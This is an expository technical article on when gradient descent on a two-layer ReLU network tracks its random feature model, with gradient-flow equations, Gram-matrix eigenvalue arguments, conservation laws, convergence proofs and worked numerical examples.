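# When gradient descent on a two-layer network tracks a random feature model, and when the two dynamics separate

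## The two models and how they are trained

A two-layer neural network computes many simple features of its input and takes their weighted sum. Training adjusts both the inner weights, which determine the features, and the outer weights, which determine how much each feature contributes to the sum. A random feature model keeps the inner weights at their random starting values and trains only the outer ones. Its features therefore never improve, and it has far fewer trainable weights, one per feature. Early in training, the two models often compute almost the same function.

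Ma, Wu and E (2020) trained both models from random starting weights, with 200 features and 100-dimensional inputs, in *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics for Two-layer Neural Network*. The two loss curves, which measure error, stayed close at first, then separated around when the random feature model's loss stopped falling, while the network's kept falling. The two models do not always separate. In *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, E, Ma and Wu (2019) used 50 training points in 10 dimensions and found that the models behaved almost identically with 1,000 features. With 50 features, both models fitted the data, but the network did so faster. With 4 features, the random feature model failed to converge, while the network fitted the data and also did well on new points.

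### The network and its frozen counterpart

Write the input as a vector x with d coordinates. A two-layer network with m neurons computes

f(x) = Σ_k a_k σ(b_k·x), with k running from 1 to m.

Here σ(z) = max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Neuron k has an inner weight vector b_k and computes the feature σ(b_k·x). The outer weight a_k, also called the outer coefficient, multiplies this feature in the sum. The width is m. The formula has no constant offsets inside σ, but appending a coordinate fixed at 1 to every x restores them.

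The random feature model uses the same formula but keeps each b_k fixed at its initial value b_k(0). The idea began as a way to save computing time. Kernel methods predict from a table of similarities between all pairs of training points, computed with a function called a kernel, and the table grows with the square of the number of points. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht proposed sending each input through a random map whose inner products approximate the kernel, then fitting a linear model on top. On a dataset of 522,000 examples, this took 25 minutes and gave a test error of 2.2%, the same test error as an exact kernel machine that took 44 hours. Their features were cosines and random grid cells, but ReLU features are used in the same way.

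Random features are a respectable method, but a network that tracks its random feature model to the end of training learns no features of its own. Its output is a weighted sum of functions fixed before training, which is a severe limitation for some targets. Gradient methods can train one ReLU neuron to imitate another fairly easily, but *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows that random features need exponentially many neurons or exponentially large weights to do the same. *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a gap for quadratic targets, using quadratic activations and unlimited data. Random features generally kept an error above zero at any fixed ratio of neurons to input dimensions, while networks with trained inner weights reached zero error once they had more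 neurons than input dimensions.

Researchers only partly understand how both layers learn together. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026) lists this as unresolved even when the target is an unknown function of the input's component along a single unknown direction.

### Loss and starting weights

Suppose there are n training points x_i with targets y_i. The residual on point i is the model's output minus the target, e_i = f(x_i) − y_i, and the training loss is

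L = (1/2n) Σ_i e_i².

The population loss is half the average squared error over the distribution that the training points come from. With unlimited data, the training loss equals it. Theorists often study training on the population loss (written n = ∞) to exclude the effects of a finite sample, and the 200-neuron experiment above used it too.

The standard setting is that of E and colleagues. Inputs have length 1 and targets lie between −1 and 1. Each b_k(0) is a uniformly random point on the unit sphere, and each a_k(0) is +β or −β with equal probability. β may shrink with the width m, for instance as 1/√m or 1/m, or be zero, in which case the untrained model outputs zero everywhere. The random feature model starts from the same weights.

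Ma and colleagues use a slightly different setup. They draw each coordinate of b_k(0) from a Gaussian with variance 1/d, which gives vectors of length close to 1 when d is large. They mostly take β = 0, having found that β = 1/√m behaves much the same. They also drop the factor ½ from the loss, so their loss values are double the ones defined here. Some authors put an extra factor of 1/m in front of the sum over neurons, which is a bigger change because it alters how fast the two layers move relative to each other.

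### Gradient flow

Gradient descent changes each weight in small steps against the slope of the loss. As the step size goes to zero, the steps approach a smooth path called gradient flow, which follows differential equations. Time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so at a step size of 0.001, one unit of time is a thousand steps.

For the full network the equations are

da_k/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i e_i σ(b_k·x_i)

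db_k/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i e_i a_k σ′(b_k·x_i) x_i

where σ′ is 1 if the neuron is active on x_i and 0 if it is not.

The first equation multiplies the neuron's feature by the residual at each training point and averages the results. The average is positive when the output is mostly too high where neuron k is active, so a_k falls, and a_k rises when the output is mostly too low there. In the second equation, a positive a_k moves the vector b_k towards active inputs on which the output is too low and away from those on which it is too high, and a negative a_k reverses these directions. Because this update is also multiplied by a_k, the inner weights of a neuron with a tiny outer weight barely move, which is why the two layers train at different speeds.

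The random feature model keeps only the first equation, with the inner weights held at b_k(0). Writing ã_k and ẽ_i for its outer weights and residuals,

dã_k/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i ẽ_i σ(b_k(0)·x_i).

Every feature value in this equation is now a constant. Collect them in a matrix Φ with n rows and m columns, whose entry in row i and column k is σ(b_k(0)·x_i). The residual vector is Φã − y, and the system becomes

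dã/dt = −(1/n) Φᵀ(Φã − y).

The right-hand side is a fixed matrix times ã plus a fixed vector, so the system is linear. The loss, (1/2n)‖Φã − y‖², is convex: it has the shape of a bowl, possibly with a flat valley at the bottom, and no local minimum sits above the global one. There is even a formula for the answer. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model*, split Φ into its singular values s_j with left and right singular vectors u_j and v_j. Starting from ã = 0, and with time measured as above, their solution is

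ã(t) = Σ_j [(1 − exp(−s_j² t/n)) / s_j] (u_j·y) v_j,

summed over the positive s_j. Anyone who wants the model after a million units of time can put in t = 1,000,000 and skip the training.

Nothing like this works for the full network in general, because the weights of its two layers multiply each other. This makes the loss non-convex even with one neuron and one training point. With x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)² for positive b. Both a = 2, b = ½ and a = ½, b = 2 fit perfectly. Halfway between them, at a = b = 1.25, the output is 1.56 and the loss is about 0.16, whereas a convex loss would be zero there.

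### The Gram matrix and the plateau

It is often easier to follow the n residuals than the weights. For the random feature model they obey

dẽ/dt = −m G ẽ, where G_ij = (1/nm) Σ_k σ(b_k(0)·x_i) σ(b_k(0)·x_j).

G is the Gram matrix, an n by n table of how similar each pair of training points is under the random features. An entry is large when the same neurons respond strongly to both points, so correcting the output on one also shifts the output on the other.

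For a wide network the average over neurons settles near its expected value, and for the ReLU that value has a closed form. For two inputs of length 1 at angle φ, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a formula that in the standard setting reads

expected σ(b·x)σ(b·x′) = [(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ] / (2πd).

For two training points 60° apart, with d = 10 and m = 100, the formula gives 0.0500 for a point with itself and 0.0304 for the pair. Treating these expected values as exact and dividing by n = 2 gives G diagonal entries of 0.0250 and off-diagonal entries of 0.0152. The eigenvalues of G are the sum and difference of these entries: 0.0402 for the direction (1, 1), in which both outputs are wrong by the same amount, and 0.0098 for (1, −1), in which they are wrong by opposite amounts. Multiplying by m gives decay rates of 4.02 and 0.98.

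If the targets are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at zero, the outputs at t = 1 are 0.80 and 0.18. Their sum and difference should both be 1, but the sum has reached 0.98 and the difference only 0.62. If the points are only 10° apart instead, the slow rate drops to 0.037. The shared error then halves in 0.14 units of time and the opposite error in about 19, so the model learns what similar inputs have in common long before it learns to distinguish them.

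With n points there are n eigenvalues. The part of the residual along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−mλt), so some parts can shrink much faster than others. Once the fast parts have gone, the loss may reach a plateau, where it almost stops falling while still above zero.

A plateau can be permanent. If the model has fewer neurons (m) than training points (n), G has at least n − m zero eigenvalues, and any error along those directions never decreases. Error also remains forever with unlimited data at any finite width, unless the target is a weighted sum of the random features. Other plateaus end, but very slowly. In the random feature experiments on slow deterioration, with m = n = 500 and d = 10, the test error stayed low from about t = 10 to t = 10⁶ and approached its much higher final value only after t = 10⁹ (in units where m has been divided out of the rates). The smallest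 eigenvalues caused both the high final error and the delay. Few people train for that long, so in practice a slow plateau can look permanent.

The full network's residuals obey an equation of the same form, with a matrix that changes during training:

de/dt = −m [G_a(t) + G_b(t)] e.

G_a comes from the movement of the outer weights and is the Gram matrix above, recomputed with the current inner weights. G_b comes from the movement of the inner weights, and its entries are (1/nm) Σ_k a_k² (x_i·x_j) σ′(b_k·x_i) σ′(b_k·x_j). At the starting weights, G_a + G_b is the Gram matrix of the tangent kernel, which governs training as long as all the weights move only slightly. The random feature model has only G_a, fixed at its starting value. The two runs therefore stay close while the network's G_a remains near that value and its G_b remains small compared with G_a.

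## Why the outer weights move first

The two layers of a neuron respond to the same signal. For neuron k, take the training inputs on which it is active, weight each one by its residual, add them up and divide by n:

g_k = (1/n) Σ_i e_i σ′(b_k·x_i) x_i.

For the ReLU, σ(z) equals z times σ′(z), which shortens the two gradient equations to

da_k/dt = −b_k·g_k

db_k/dt = −a_k g_k.

The inner weight vector b_k starts with length 1 and the outer weight a_k starts at or near 0, so b_k barely moves until a_k grows. By then, the remaining error may be too small to move b_k much.

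### Two speed limits

The vector g_k is short when the loss is small. Every input has length 1, so g_k is no longer than the average size of the residuals, which in turn is at most their root mean square, √(2L). Hence

|da_k/dt| ≤ ‖b_k‖ √(2L)

‖db_k/dt‖ ≤ |a_k| √(2L).

E and colleagues base their comparison of the two models on this pair of inequalities. With β = 0 and targets between −1 and 1, √(2L) never exceeds 1, because it is at most 1 at the start and gradient flow never raises the loss. So when a neuron has ‖b_k‖ = 1 and a_k = 0.01, its outer weight changes at a rate of at most 1 and its inner weights at a rate of at most 0.01.

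Both inequalities give only upper bounds on speed, so the second proves that inner weights with a small coefficient move slowly, but the first does not prove that outer weights move quickly. If b_k is orthogonal to g_k, for example, the outer weight does not move at all, however large the error. How fast the outer weights move depends on the data and on how much the current features can still contribute.

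### From speed to distance

Adding up the second limit over time bounds how far the inner weights have moved from their starting point:

‖b_k(t) − b_k(0)‖ ≤ ∫ |a_k(s)| √(2L(s)) ds, with s running from 0 to t.

For b_k to move far, the coefficient a_k and the error must both be large enough at the same time, for long enough. If the error disappears while a_k is still small, b_k ends up almost where it began, but even a small a_k can eventually move b_k a long way if the error persists.

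The two limits also feed each other, since a longer b_k allows a_k to grow faster and the reverse. E and colleagues solve the coupled inequalities with hyperbolic functions. For β = 0 and √(2L) at most 1, the argument gives |a_k(t)| ≤ sinh t and ‖b_k(t)‖ ≤ cosh t, and putting the first of these into the displacement bound gives

‖b_k(t) − b_k(0)‖ ≤ cosh t − 1.

For small t, the bound on the outer weight, sinh t, is close to t, and the bound on the inner weights' movement, cosh t − 1, is close to t²/2. At t = 0.1, the outer weight can have reached at most about 0.1, while the inner weights can have moved at most about 0.005. At t = 0.01, the bounds are about 0.01 and 0.00005. These bounds hold at any width and for any training set in the standard setting, but by t = 3 they have grown to 10.0 and 9.1 and rule out very little. A wide network can finish training before t = 0.1, but a narrow one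 may still be training long after t = 3.

### Length is tied to the outer weight, direction is not

The shortened equations contain a second, exact relation. Multiply the first by a_k and take the inner product of the second with b_k. Both right-hand sides become −a_k b_k·g_k, so

a_k da_k/dt = b_k·db_k/dt.

The left side is half the rate of change of a_k², and the right side is half the rate of change of ‖b_k‖², so ‖b_k‖² − a_k² stays constant throughout gradient flow. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove this for every hidden neuron of a fully connected network of any depth, with ReLU, leaky ReLU or linear units and any differentiable loss. In a deeper network, the conserved quantity is the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

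The cause is that doubling b_k and halving a_k leaves the neuron's contribution a_k σ(b_k·x) unchanged for every x. The loss is therefore constant under this kind of rescaling, so gradient flow has no component in that direction.

From a_k = 0 and ‖b_k‖ = 1, the law gives

‖b_k‖ = √(1 + a_k²).

The inner weight vector's length ‖b_k‖ is 1.001 at a_k = 0.05 and 1.41 at a_k = 1. In a neuron that starts this way, the inner weight vector never becomes shorter than it was at the start, and the outer weight always stays smaller than that vector's length. The inner weights' speed limit is |a_k|/‖b_k‖ times the outer weight's. This ratio is 0.05 at a_k = 0.05 and 0.71 at a_k = 1, where the inner limit is not far below the outer one.

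Du and colleagues studied how the law keeps layers balanced. If all weights start small, the conserved difference is small too, so the layers must have nearly equal size once the weights have grown. In the standard setting here, the same law preserves an imbalance because the difference starts at 1 − β². With small coefficients, nearly all of each neuron's weight stays in the inner layer.

Actual training uses finite steps, which break the law slightly. Expanding the squares shows that one step of size η changes ‖b_k‖² − a_k² by exactly

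η² [a_k² ‖g_k‖² − (b_k·g_k)²].

*Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for whole layers and reports a measured relative drift below 0.003% at small step sizes. With η = 0.001, √(2L) at most 1 and a neuron of length about 1, a thousand steps change the difference by at most about 0.001. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a sample of the data, the error also grows no faster than η² times the number of steps, provided the gradients stay bounded. Halving the step size therefore halves this bound over a fixed training time.

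The law also held up well in a larger network that Du and colleagues trained, which had three layers, 1,000 inputs and 1,000 training points. In one run, the layers' total squared weights started at roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the first two totals had each grown by about 45, to 55.50 and 45.65, but the gap between them had grown only from about 9 to 9.85. In a second run, where the layers started at equal size, the totals reached about 43 and the gaps between neighbouring layers never exceeded 0.14.

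None of this limits changes in the direction of b_k, which matters more than its length for a ReLU neuron because the direction determines which inputs activate the neuron. Changing the length only rescales the feature, which the outer weight could do anyway. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) separates changes in direction from changes in length. In the notation used here, the direction of b_k turns at a rate equal to |a_k|/‖b_k‖ times the component of g_k perpendicular to b_k.

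Suppose a coefficient stays at 0.05 while a steady sideways signal of 0.1 keeps turning b_k in the same direction. The vector turns by 0.005 radians per unit of time. After 100 units it has turned by half a radian, about 29 degrees, but its length is still 1.001. Someone who monitored only the lengths of the inner weights would conclude that the features had not changed. Kunin and colleagues find that when the inner weights are much larger than the outer ones, directions stay effectively frozen while the coefficients fit the data. They also find that if there are too few neurons for a fit, the directions turn after a delay that depends on the size of the imbalance.

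### One training point, worked through

The smallest useful example has a single training point x of length 1 with target 1, in d = 10 dimensions, and β = 0. About half of the neurons are active on x. For a random unit vector b_k, b_k·x has a mean square of 1/10, so we give every active neuron the feature value √(1/10) ≈ 0.316. The inactive neurons never move because they receive no gradient.

We first hold the inner weights fixed. With m = 1,000, 500 neurons are active, and the error decays at a rate equal to the sum of their squared features, 500 × 0.1 = 50. The output starts at 0 and the target is 1, so the residual is −exp(−50t). Each active outer weight grows at a rate of 0.316 exp(−50t) and approaches 0.316/50, or about 0.0063. As a check, 500 neurons each contributing 0.0063 × 0.316 give the target output of 1.

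This solution also gives the distance the inner weights would have moved if they had not been frozen. Each b_k would have moved towards x at speed a_k(t) exp(−50t), covering a total distance of 0.316/(2 × 50²), or about 0.00006. The angle between b_k and x would barely have changed, so freezing the inner weights was a good approximation.

With m = 10 there are five active neurons and the decay rate is 0.5. The same formulas give a final a_k of 0.63 and a movement of 0.63. A movement that large towards x would triple the neuron's feature value, from 0.316 to 0.95, so the frozen calculation's assumption that this value stays constant does not hold at this width.

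The full network can be solved exactly here too. Let τ be the error accumulated so far, that is, the integral of 1 − f(x) over time. While a neuron is active, its outer weight and feature value follow

a_k = 0.316 sinh τ and b_k·x = 0.316 cosh τ.

The output is the sum of their products over the active neurons, (m/40) sinh 2τ, and training ends when this reaches 1.

| Width m | Error decay rate, inner weights frozen | Final a_k, frozen | Movement of b_k, frozen estimate | Final a_k, both layers trained | Movement of b_k, both layers trained |
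|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.063 | 0.0063 | 0.062 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.0063 | 0.000063 | 0.0063 | 0.000063 |

At m = 1,000 the two calculations agree to the precision shown, and at m = 100 they differ by a few per cent. At m = 10 the frozen estimate is too high for both layers. As the inner weights turn towards x, the feature value grows from 0.316 to 0.51, so the network fits the target with smaller coefficients than the random feature model does. The angle between each active b_k and x falls from 72 to 62 degrees, while the length of b_k rises only to 1.08. The network and the random feature model both output 1 at the training point but differ elsewhere.

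The example also shows how loose the speed limits can be. The ratio of the inner weights' actual speed to the outer weight's is a_k/(b_k·x). At m = 1,000 this ratio never exceeds 0.02, so the outer weights are always at least 50 times as fast. At m = 10 it reaches 0.78, while the ratio of the limits reaches only 0.37. The outer weight stays well below its limit because b_k is nearly perpendicular to x. In 100 dimensions a typical feature value is 0.1, so a coefficient of 0.1 is enough to make the two layers move at the same speed.

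### Why the movement shrinks as 1/m²

Making the network ten times wider cuts the outer weights by a factor of ten and the movement of the inner weights by a factor of a hundred. The distance b_k moves is roughly its coefficient times the error times how long the error lasts. The coefficient is ten times smaller because more neurons contribute to the output, and the error vanishes ten times sooner because all those neurons reduce it together.

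With several training points, the slowest part of the error sets the duration. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix with its expected entries. If the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−mλt), the displacement argument of E and colleagues bounds the change in each a_k by 2p and the movement of each b_k by 2p², for β = 0 and

p = 4√L(0)/(mλ).

Proving that the loss falls this fast requires a very wide network, and the proofs in the next section are largely about that condition. In the one-point example, where λ = 1/20, these bounds are about 18 times too large for the outer weights and 100 times too large for the inner weights, but their dependence on m is correct in both cases.

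The dependence on λ can matter as much as the width. Moving the two training points in the previous section from 60 to 10 degrees apart makes p about 26 times larger and the bound on the inner movement about 700 times larger. When two nearly identical inputs have different targets, the model must produce a large difference in output from features that respond almost equally to both, and this requires large coefficients and a long training time. The number of neurons needed to freeze the features therefore depends on the data.

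If the outer weights start at ±β instead of zero, the inner weights can move immediately, and E and colleagues' bound on their movement gains a term 2βp. For β = 1/√m, this term shrinks as m^(−3/2), which is slower than 1/m² but still faster than the 1/m change in the outer weights. Ma and colleagues therefore expect the gap in speed to appear early in training whenever β is 1/√m or a higher power of 1/m, as long as the network is wide enough.

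### The speeds in an actual run

Ma and colleagues summarise the wide case as a separation of time scales, in which the outer weights move at a speed of order 1 and the inner weights at a speed of order 1/(λm). The theorem behind this estimate covers only networks with far more neurons than training points, but they also measured each layer's speed in networks with a modest number of neurons, trained on the population loss and so with unlimited data. While these networks were still tracking the random feature model, the outer layer moved much faster than the inner layer, whose weights hardly changed. The early gap in speed therefore appears well outside the range that the theorem covers, as the t and t²/2 growth bounds would suggest.

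The outer weights do not stay faster forever. When the random feature model reaches the lowest loss its fixed features allow, the slope of the loss is zero in every outer weight, which means that b_k·g_k = 0 for every neuron. If a network has tracked the model to this point, its outer weights have almost stopped moving. Its inner weights still move at speed |a_k| ‖g_k‖, and g_k need not be zero if some error remains. Because g_k is now perpendicular to b_k, this motion turns b_k without changing its length. How soon the turning noticeably affects the loss depends mainly on how large the outer weights have become by then.

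## Proofs that the network stays close to the random feature model

The inner weights of a wide network barely move if the loss falls fast. But the loss is guaranteed to fall fast only if the inner weights barely move, since otherwise the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix that drive the decay could shrink. E and colleagues give two proofs that avoid this circularity. One covers the whole of training but requires an enormous width. The other requires only about as many neurons as training points, but covers only a short period at the start.

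### A guarantee for the whole of training

Write G(t) for G_a + G_b, the matrix that governs the network's residuals. The smallest eigenvalue of the expected G_a, called λ in the previous section, becomes λ_a here, because the inner-weight part needs an eigenvalue of its own. Let K_b be the matrix with entries

(1/n) (x_i·x_j) × expected σ′(b·x_i)σ′(b·x_j)

for a random unit vector b, and let λ_b be its smallest eigenvalue. The starting G_b is close to β²K_b. (The paper's printed definition of K_b repeats the kernel of the outer-weight part. This is a misprint, since the later steps need the formula above.) The theorem assumes that λ_a and λ_b are both positive, which fails if, for instance, two training inputs coincide.

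In the proof below, μ = λ_a + β²λ_b, and the distance between two matrices is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

1. Each entry of G(0) is an average over m independent neurons, so in a wide network it lies close to its expected value. With high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of G(0) is at least ¾μ.
2. As long as G(t) stays within a distance ¼μ of G(0), its smallest eigenvalue is at least ½μ. The loss then satisfies L(t) ≤ exp(−mμt) L(0).
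3. A loss that falls this fast leaves the weights little time to move. The displacement bounds from the previous section apply, with μ in place of λ in the definition of p.
4. Such small movements change G only slightly. In a wide enough network the change is strictly less than ¼μ.
5. Suppose that G nevertheless reaches the edge of the neighbourhood at some first moment. Steps 2 to 4 hold up to that moment, so G has moved by strictly less than ¼μ, which is a contradiction. G therefore never gets there, and the exponential decay continues for all time.

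The fourth step accounts for most of the width. G_a causes little trouble, because the ReLU never changes faster than its input. G_b contains σ′, which jumps between 0 and 1, so a neuron whose starting vector is almost perpendicular to x_i can switch on or off after a tiny movement. Only a small fraction of neurons lie that close to the boundary, but controlling their effect on all n² entries of the matrix is expensive. For a fixed probability of failure, and up to a logarithm, the resulting condition is

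m ≥ constant × n²/λ⁴,

where λ is the smaller of λ_a and λ_b.

The smallest eigenvalue of a Gram matrix cannot exceed its smallest diagonal entry, which here is at most 1/n. The factor 1/λ⁴ is therefore at least n⁴, and the condition requires at least order n⁶ neurons, where n⁶ is 10¹⁸ for a thousand training points. In the standard setting, the diagonal entries of the expected G_a equal 1/(2dn), which adds a factor of 16d⁴.

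Much of this comes from the method of proof. E and colleagues remark that a small β makes G_b unimportant, and β = 0 shows how much that helps. G_b then starts at zero and, since each |a_k| is at most 2p, never exceeds 4p² in size, whichever neurons switch, so the jumps no longer matter. Repeating the five steps with β = 0 shows that

m ≥ (8/λ_a²) ln(2n²/δ)

is enough for a failure probability of δ. At best this is of order n² log n, which is still far more than anyone would use but a long way below n⁶.

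### How far apart the two functions can be

The second theorem compares the outputs of the network and the random feature model during training, at an arbitrary input x of length 1. Exponential decay of the loss is not enough to show that they compute the same function, because two models can fit the same training points and disagree everywhere else.

Let g_a(x) be the vector of similarities between x and the n training points under the starting features, normalised like the entries of G_a. Let g(x,t) be the corresponding vector for the network at time t, including the inner-weight part. The network's output at x changes at the rate −m g(x,t)·e(t), and the random feature model's output f̃ at the rate −m g_a(x)·ẽ(t). Both start from the same function, so

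f(x) − f̃(x) = −m ∫ [g(x,s) − g_a(x)]·e(s) ds − m ∫ g_a(x)·[e(s) − ẽ(s)] ds,

with s running from 0 to t.

The first integral is the error from the change of kernel. The difference g − g_a is small because the inner weights have hardly moved and the outer weights are small. The residual e(s) also decays exponentially, so the integral stays small however long training lasts.

The second integral comes from the difference between the two models' residuals on the training points. Writing u = e − ẽ, this difference obeys

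du/dt = −m G_a(0) u + m [G_a(0) − G(t)] e, with u(0) = 0.

The mismatch between the two matrices keeps adding to u, but in proportion to a shrinking residual, and the first term pulls u back towards zero. The two models may therefore fit the training points at slightly different speeds, but the difference between their predictions at those points fades.

For β ≤ 1 and the width condition above, E and colleagues conclude that with high probability

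|f(x) − f̃(x)| ≤ C (1/√m + β + √m β³)

for every x of length 1 and every time t. The constant C does not depend on m or β, but it grows as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks. The bound tends to zero with increasing width whenever β shrinks faster than m^(−1/6). With β = 1/√m, it is of order 1/√m.

These rates are loose because the last lines of the proof round several terms up. The intermediate estimates give a gap of order 1/m² + β² + √m β³ for fixed data, which is 1/m² for β = 0 and 1/m for β = 1/√m. The one-point example from the previous section, where β = 0, agrees with the 1/m² rate. During training, the largest difference between the two models' outputs at the training point is about 0.008 at m = 100 and about 0.00008 at m = 1,000. That is a hundredfold decrease, while a rate of 1/√m would give a decrease by a factor of about three.

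The targets enter the argument only through the starting loss, so the first theorem applies to random labels as well as to a meaningful function. E and colleagues tested this with 50 random inputs in 50 dimensions and labels drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. They trained a 10,000-neuron network with six values of β. The training loss fell exponentially in every run, even with β = m, where the outer weights started at ±10,000.

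The theorem does not cover this experiment. With n = 50, n⁶ is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, more than a million times the experiment's width, and even the milder condition for β = 0 would require at least two billion neurons. Gradient descent evidently converges at widths far below what the proof requires. The experiment did not compare the network with a random feature model, so it supports the first theorem but not the second. The 1,000-feature run described at the start is better evidence that the network tracks the random feature model at realistic widths.

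A network that satisfies the conditions of the second theorem trains easily, like the random feature model, but it also shares that model's weaknesses, including a lower bound on test error for some targets.

### Convexity in place of eigenvalues

The all-time proof requires a positive smallest eigenvalue because it shows that every component of the error goes to zero. If a good fit is enough, the components that shrink slowest can be ignored. An older argument does this using the convexity of the outer-layer problem.

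Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, proved a guarantee of this type for stochastic gradient descent on all the weights of a network. The result covers two-layer networks and deeper ones, up to a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input dimension. The conjugate kernel is the similarity function defined by the random features of the untrained network. Daniely showed that if the loss is convex with bounded slope and the output layer starts at zero, a wide enough network reaches an expected loss within ε of that of the best function with norm at most M in this kernel's class.

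Daniely first shows that some set of outer weights W*, with norm at most M/√m, nearly matches the best function in the class when applied to the untrained network's features. If only the outer layer trained, the problem would be convex and standard results would guarantee success. The proof then bounds how far the lower layers move and shows that W* remains a good choice of outer weights throughout training, so the convex argument still works even though the features change.

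Daniely's theorem guarantees that the trained network's loss is about as low as that of the best member of the kernel class, but it doesn't show that the network computes nearly the same function as the random feature model during training. It still implies that gradient descent learns polynomials of any fixed degree with a polynomial number of neurons and steps, though Daniely noted that the polynomial bounding these numbers has a rather large degree. For a fixed architecture, his condition requires a width of order M⁶/ε⁴, up to a logarithm. He measured how much the guarantee covers by capacity, which is roughly the number of samples needed to learn a class. For a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons, the class that the network is guaranteed to learn has a capacity of order m^(1/3), compared with m² for all the functions that the network can represent.

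### A guarantee for a short time at moderate width

E and colleagues apply the same idea to the squared loss and compare the network directly with its random feature model. They take β = c/m for a constant c, which may be zero, and assume that the training targets are exact values of a function of the form

f*(x) = average of a*(b) σ(b·x) over all unit vectors b,

with |a*(b)| ≤ γ for some finite γ ≥ 1, and with f* between −1 and 1. Such a function is a random feature model with infinitely many neurons and no very large outer weights. A finite model with outer weights a*(b_k)/m replaces the average with a random sample of m directions. Its squared error is of order γ²/m, and its outer weight vector, also written a* below, has length at most γ/√m.

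Smooth targets meet this condition more easily than sharp ones. The linear function w·x, with w of length 1, meets it with a*(b) = 2d(w·b), so γ = 2d. A single ReLU neuron does not meet it, because representing the neuron exactly would require putting all the weight on one direction b.

To see how convexity replaces the eigenvalue condition, consider the quantity

J(t) = t [L(ã(t)) − L(a*)] + ½‖ã(t) − a*‖²,

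where L(ã) is the random feature model's training loss with outer weights ã. Differentiating along gradient flow gives

dJ/dt = [L(ã) − L(a*) − ∇L(ã)·(ã − a*)] − t‖∇L(ã)‖².

A convex function never lies below its tangent, so the bracket is at most zero and J never increases. Comparing J(t) with J(0) and dropping a term that cannot be negative leaves

L(ã(t)) ≤ L(a*) + ‖ã(0) − a*‖²/(2t).

This bound contains no eigenvalue, so nearly identical training inputs don't affect its last term, although they greatly enlarge the displacement bounds. The last term depends on the distance from the starting weights to one good solution. For β = 0 this distance is at most γ/√m, so the last term is at most γ²/(2mt). Without the eigenvalue condition, however, the guaranteed rate is 1/t instead of exponential, and the bound converges only to the loss of a*, which is usually not zero.

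It remains to compare the network with this model. Its error has three sources:

- the random feature model's own error,
- the difference between the two sets of outer weights,
- the movement of the inner weights.

The growth bounds of the previous section show that the last two are small early in training. Those bounds hold at any width, so this proof avoids circularity by showing that the weights stay near their initial values without relying on a decrease in the loss.

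The resulting bound on the population loss contains a term of order 1/(mt), which falls with training time, a term 1/√n from the finite sample, a term 1/m from the finite number of features, and several terms that grow with t. For m > n, the choice t = √n/m makes the first term equal to 1/√n. Training further could not reduce the sampling error, and it would let the growing terms catch up. Stopping at this time gives a population loss of order

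1/m + 1/√n.

E and colleagues call this range of widths mildly over-parameterised. After the stopping time, the training loss stays within a bound of the same order because gradient flow never increases it. The bound on new data applies only at the stopping time, because the weights may later grow large enough to overfit.

With n = 1,000 training points and m = 10,000 neurons, the stopping time is √1,000/10,000, or about 0.0032. If training starts from β = 0, each outer weight has reached at most about 0.0032 by then, and each inner weight vector has moved by at most about 0.000005. The dominant term in the gap between the two models' outputs is of order n^(3/2)/m², or about 0.0003 before constants. The population loss is of order 0.0001 + 0.0316, or about 0.032, and nearly all of it comes from the sample-size term. The theorem that covers all training times and general β would require at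 least 10¹⁸ neurons for the same training set.

The figure of 0.032 omits a constant that, by the formula in the proof, is above 17,000 even for the simplest targets. Since the starting loss is at most ½, the theorem guarantees nothing about the actual loss at this sample size. It is useful for showing how the error scales as m and n grow. The weight bounds of 0.0032 and 0.000005 have no hidden constants, so they hold as stated.

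The guarantee also covers narrower networks, but at a slower rate. If the number of neurons m is below about n^(7/8), which is 420 for n = 1,000 points, the best stopping time in this analysis is m^(−3/7) and the error is of order m^(−4/7). With 100 neurons, the stopping time is t = 0.14 and the error is of order 0.07. Above n^(7/8) neurons, the rate is 1/√n and more neurons do not improve it.

### What the models learn in this period

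A stopping time of 0.0032 is very early, as a direct calculation shows. If the inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit sphere, data are unlimited, and β = 0, the expected kernel of the random feature model separates the target by polynomial degree, and each part of the error decays at its own rate. For large d, the rate is about m/(2πd) for the constant part, m/(4d²) for the linear part and m/(2πd³) for the quadratic part. The table gives exact values for d = 10 and m = 10,000. Its last column gives the bound cosh t − 1 at the time when that part of the error has halved.

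| Part of the target | Decay rate | Error left at t = 0.0032 | Time to halve the error | Most an inner weight vector can have moved by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 167 | 59% | 0.0041 | 0.000009 |
| Linear | 25 | 92% | 0.028 | 0.0004 |
| Quadratic | 1.4 | 99.6% | 0.50 | 0.13 |

At the stopping time for 1,000 samples, the model has learned about two fifths of the target's average value and very little else. This is consistent with the size of the constant in the theorem. The stopping time grows with the sample size, so a model with more data has more time to learn the finer parts of the target.

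The last column gives better support for the comparison between the two models. The constant and linear parts halve before any inner weight vector can have moved by more than 0.0004, so the network cannot differ much from the random feature model on these parts. With only 100 neurons, every rate is a hundred times lower. The linear part then takes 2.8 units of time to halve, and by then the bound on movement is about 7, which is too large to rule anything out.

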